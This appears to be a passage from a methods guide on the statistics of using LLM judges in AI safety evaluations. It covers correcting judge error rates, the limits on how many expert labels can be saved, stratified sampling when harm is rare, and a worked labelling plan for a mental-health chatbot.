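| Correlation with experts (*r*) | Expert labels saved | Labels that do the work of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 273 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 225 |
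| 0.7 | 49% | 153 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 57 |

The judge in the example has a correlation of about 0.66, so it saves roughly 43%.

The same formula applies to any proxy, including a keyword rule or a citation count. If citations correlate with panel scores at 0.7, as they did for Clinical Medicine in the 2014 REF, a panel that only wanted the field's average score could have read about half as many papers. A negative correlation of the same strength would be just as informative.

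Combining a judge's scores with another measure can save more expert labels than using either alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of the method that predicts the expert label from the judge's label and other features of the item. Among the 100 leading medical journals, ChatGPT's scores alone would save about 25% of the labels and citations alone about 8%. Using both would save 38%, according to the standard formula for predicting from two measures. This is more than the sum of the separate savings because ChatGPT and citations tended to err in opposite directions, so each partly corrects the other. Their disagreement made citations a bad test of ChatGPT, but it would make them useful alongside its scores, at least if the REF measure is a fair guide to quality.

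### Why a judge often can't do better than half

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it is judging can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. The paper focuses on evaluating new models that are better than any available judge.

A judge can save at most half the expert labels when it agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. In a safety test, a model succeeds when its output is acceptable, so this limit applies to every judge that is no more accurate than always answering "safe". For example, if 95% of outputs are acceptable and a judge agrees with the experts on 94% of all outputs, it can save at most half the labels.

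A judge can also fail to reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful and a judge flags a random 5%. It agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and gets the overall rate right on average, but its labels have zero correlation with theirs.

The limit is less strict for better judges, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could cut the labels needed to a quarter. The proof assumes yes/no labels and a random sample, so a team that chooses its sample carefully may do somewhat better. Dorner and colleagues think larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task itself, which is plausible for some safety questions. For example, recognising that a reply contains a working password is easier than keeping a model from revealing one.

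In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yes/no judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Current judges would give different figures, but the proof still holds.

### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct its flag rate directly. The judge flags some harmful outputs correctly and some acceptable ones by mistake:

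observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of outputs, with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.80. The corrected rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%.

Suppose the 0.80 came from checking the judge against a keyword rule that misses the same subtle harms as the judge, and expert labels would have put the judge's sensitivity at 0.50. The corrected rate is then 0.07/0.45, or 15.6%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the team would have reported about 930 harmful ones when there were about 1,560, and they could not have found the mistake from the judge's output alone.

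*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flag rate. The interval can be wide. If the team in the example measured both error rates from 300 random expert labels, the margin around 9.3% would be about 3.7 points. Counting the harmful outputs among those 300 would give a margin of 3.3 points, so using the judge with this correction would make the estimate less precise. Tuned prediction-powered inference would give a margin of about 2.5 points.

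Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even at 90% the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 5%, both must be about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

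Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of chatbots from the same website, using between 40 and 50 human labels for each pair. With the error-rate correction, the 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate had widths of 0.76 to 0.96, which is nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. With tuned prediction-powered inference, the widths were 0.27 to 0.30. But 45 human labels alone would give a width of about 0.25, so these judges were too weak to reduce the number of human labels needed.

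The error-rate correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a labeled random sample of the outputs being tested. The correction can use a labeled set with any mix of harmful and acceptable outputs, provided the judge's error rates are the same on that set as on the outputs being tested. A team can then deliberately collect harmful examples, or reuse its labels when the share of harmful outputs changes.

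### Borrowed error rates

The same advantage gives teams a reason to reuse error rates where they don't apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested such reuse on two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When the correction used one set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with another, and both intervals excluded zero.

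The judges were far better at scoring Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means no better than chance. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies errors. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, estimating it at about 14 points.

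Fiedler recommends calculating this number for each tested model and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share error rates between models. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check found no clear difference, but correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 six to nine points behind the other model.

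Borrowing a judge's error rates from other data is just as risky. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to estimate what share of images in part of a benchmark had wrong labels. The estimate ranged from 42% to 87% with judge error rates taken from four other image sets, and was 48% with rates measured against human labels.

Readers can spot these problems only if the evaluation report includes the right figures. Under Fiedler's checklist, a report should give the correction method, the number of human labels and whether they cover every tested model, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and intervals, stating which sources of uncertainty they include. If the checks look bad, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than try other corrections until one gives the result they want.

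### When harm is rare

If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 300 labeled outputs will contain about three harmful ones, with a 5% chance of containing none. A team can't tell from three cases whether its judge catches half of all harmful outputs or nearly all of them.

Experts therefore need to read more of the outputs that look suspicious. Cheap labels are very useful here, because they can decide what experts read without deciding what counts as harmful. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 10,000 replies, and a keyword rule or a second judge flags 600 of the rest. Experts label 100 from each group:

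| Group | Replies | Labelled | Harmful | Each label stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 400 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Only another check flags | 600 | 100 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Nothing flags | 9,000 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Weighting each label by the number of replies it stands for gives 98 harmful replies in 10,000, or about 1%. Without the weighting, the rate would appear to be nearly 8% (23 of 300). The judge seems to catch 80 of the 98, a sensitivity of 82%.

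The last row is the weak point, because finding no harm in 100 replies is compatible with a harm rate of up to 3% by the usual 95% standard, or 270 of the 9,000 replies. With 270 missed harms, the judge's sensitivity would be only 22%. Labelling 450 replies from this group and finding no harm would lower the upper limit from 270 to 60, but the sensitivity could still be as low as about 50%. A test on ordinary outputs can estimate a rare harm's overall rate reasonably well, but it needs a great many labels to show that a judge misses little.

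The alternative is to collect harmful cases directly and count how many the judge misses. If it misses none of *n* cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With 60 expert-confirmed cases, that limit is about 5%, and a single miss raises it to nearly 8%. The team must find the cases without using the judge, because if they all come from what the judge flagged, it will have missed none of them.

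In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) get more from few expert labels by estimating the harm rate and the judge's error rates together. Their method restricts each error rate to a range that the expert labels make plausible. For example, if the judge caught 8 of 10 harmful cases, the method keeps its estimate of the judge's sensitivity between about 0.60 and 0.88. This can introduce a small bias, but it prevents a few odd labels from producing an absurd result.

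One version of the method divides outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately, since a judge is usually more accurate when its confidence is high. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest reductions when labels were scarcest. Without the groups, the reduction was at most 9%.

### The UK AI Security Institute's model

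The methods so far correct an average. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use a statistical model to find out why a judge and experts differ. In their running example, a researcher and a judge both score 100 answers from 1 to 10, half of them from chatbot A and half from chatbot B. The model places each answer on a hidden quality scale:

position = baseline + effect of who scored it + effect of which chatbot wrote it

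Cut-off points on this scale convert the position into a score. If the judge's effect is one unit lower than the researcher's, an answer with a 50% chance of getting at least 7 from the researcher has a 27% chance of getting at least 7 from the judge. The approach is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate.

Researchers can add terms to the statistical model to test for other suspected biases. A term for each combination of judge and chatbot shows whether a judge favours its own model family, and a term for answer length shows whether it rewards padding. With several human scorers, the statistical model also estimates how strict each scorer is and how far LLM judges as a group differ from people as a group.

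In one example of poor agreement, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning that scorers agreed less than would be expected by chance. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers adjusted for each scorer's general strictness, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness.

Dubois and colleagues used simulated data for every example, so they showed how to use the model but not how well it works on real safety tests. Researchers also can't use the model to determine whose standard is right.

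### A plan for one safety judge

Suppose a team wants to use a judge on a chatbot's replies to people in mental-health crises. The team has 10,000 test replies and expects about 1% to be harmful. The judge flags 400.

The team needs two sets of expert labels. To estimate the rate of harm, clinicians label 650 ordinary replies: 100 that the judge flagged, 100 that only a keyword rule or second judge flagged, and 450 that nothing flagged. To measure how often the judge misses harm, they confirm 120 harmful replies gathered from user complaints, earlier tests and deliberate attempts to provoke the chatbot. Half should be vivid and half dry, since a judge's sensitivity can depend on style. If the judge misses none of the 60 replies in one style, that would put its miss rate for that style below about 5%. If a third of the candidates turn out to be acceptable, the clinicians will need to read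 180 to find 120 harmful ones.

The clinicians agree on written criteria first and practise on about 30 other replies. They then label without seeing the judge's verdict or the chatbot's name, and give an overall verdict before they go through the criteria.

Two clinicians rate every reply separately, and a third rates those on which they disagree. With one clinician per reply, the team could cover twice as many replies, but when harm is rare, many of the replies labeled harmful would be acceptable. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful and that a clinician wrongly calls 2% of the acceptable ones harmful. One clinician per reply would then produce 198 false labels of harm and about 100 true ones. With two clinicians and a tie-breaker, the number of false labels falls to about 12, provided that the clinicians' mistakes are independent. The team should keep the individual ratings so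 that any differences in standards stay visible.

With disagreements on a tenth of the replies, this comes to about 1,750 ratings, or 87 hours of clinicians' time at three minutes per rating.

**When to repeat it.** Gautam and colleagues treat a change to any part of a scoring set-up, such as the judge, its instructions or the test scenarios, as creating a new instrument whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. That is a sensible rule for reporting, but not every change requires new expert labels:

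| What changed | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | Run the new judge on the replies that clinicians have already labelled |
| The tested chatbot | Have clinicians label about 150 random replies from the new chatbot, and confirm new harmful ones |
| The topics, languages or kinds of user | Do the same for the new kind of conversation |
| The criteria for a safe reply | Have clinicians relabel the existing replies |

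The 150 random replies would measure specificity to within about 3.5 percentage points, but only one or two of them would be harmful, so the new chatbot also needs its own set of harmful replies.

Old labels also lose value if the team keeps adjusting the judge's instructions until it matches them. Setting aside a third of the labels for a final check would prevent this. Between repeats, the keyword rule can serve as a cheap warning. If the rule usually disagrees with the judge on 6% of replies but disagrees on 12% one week, clinicians should read a sample of the new disagreements.
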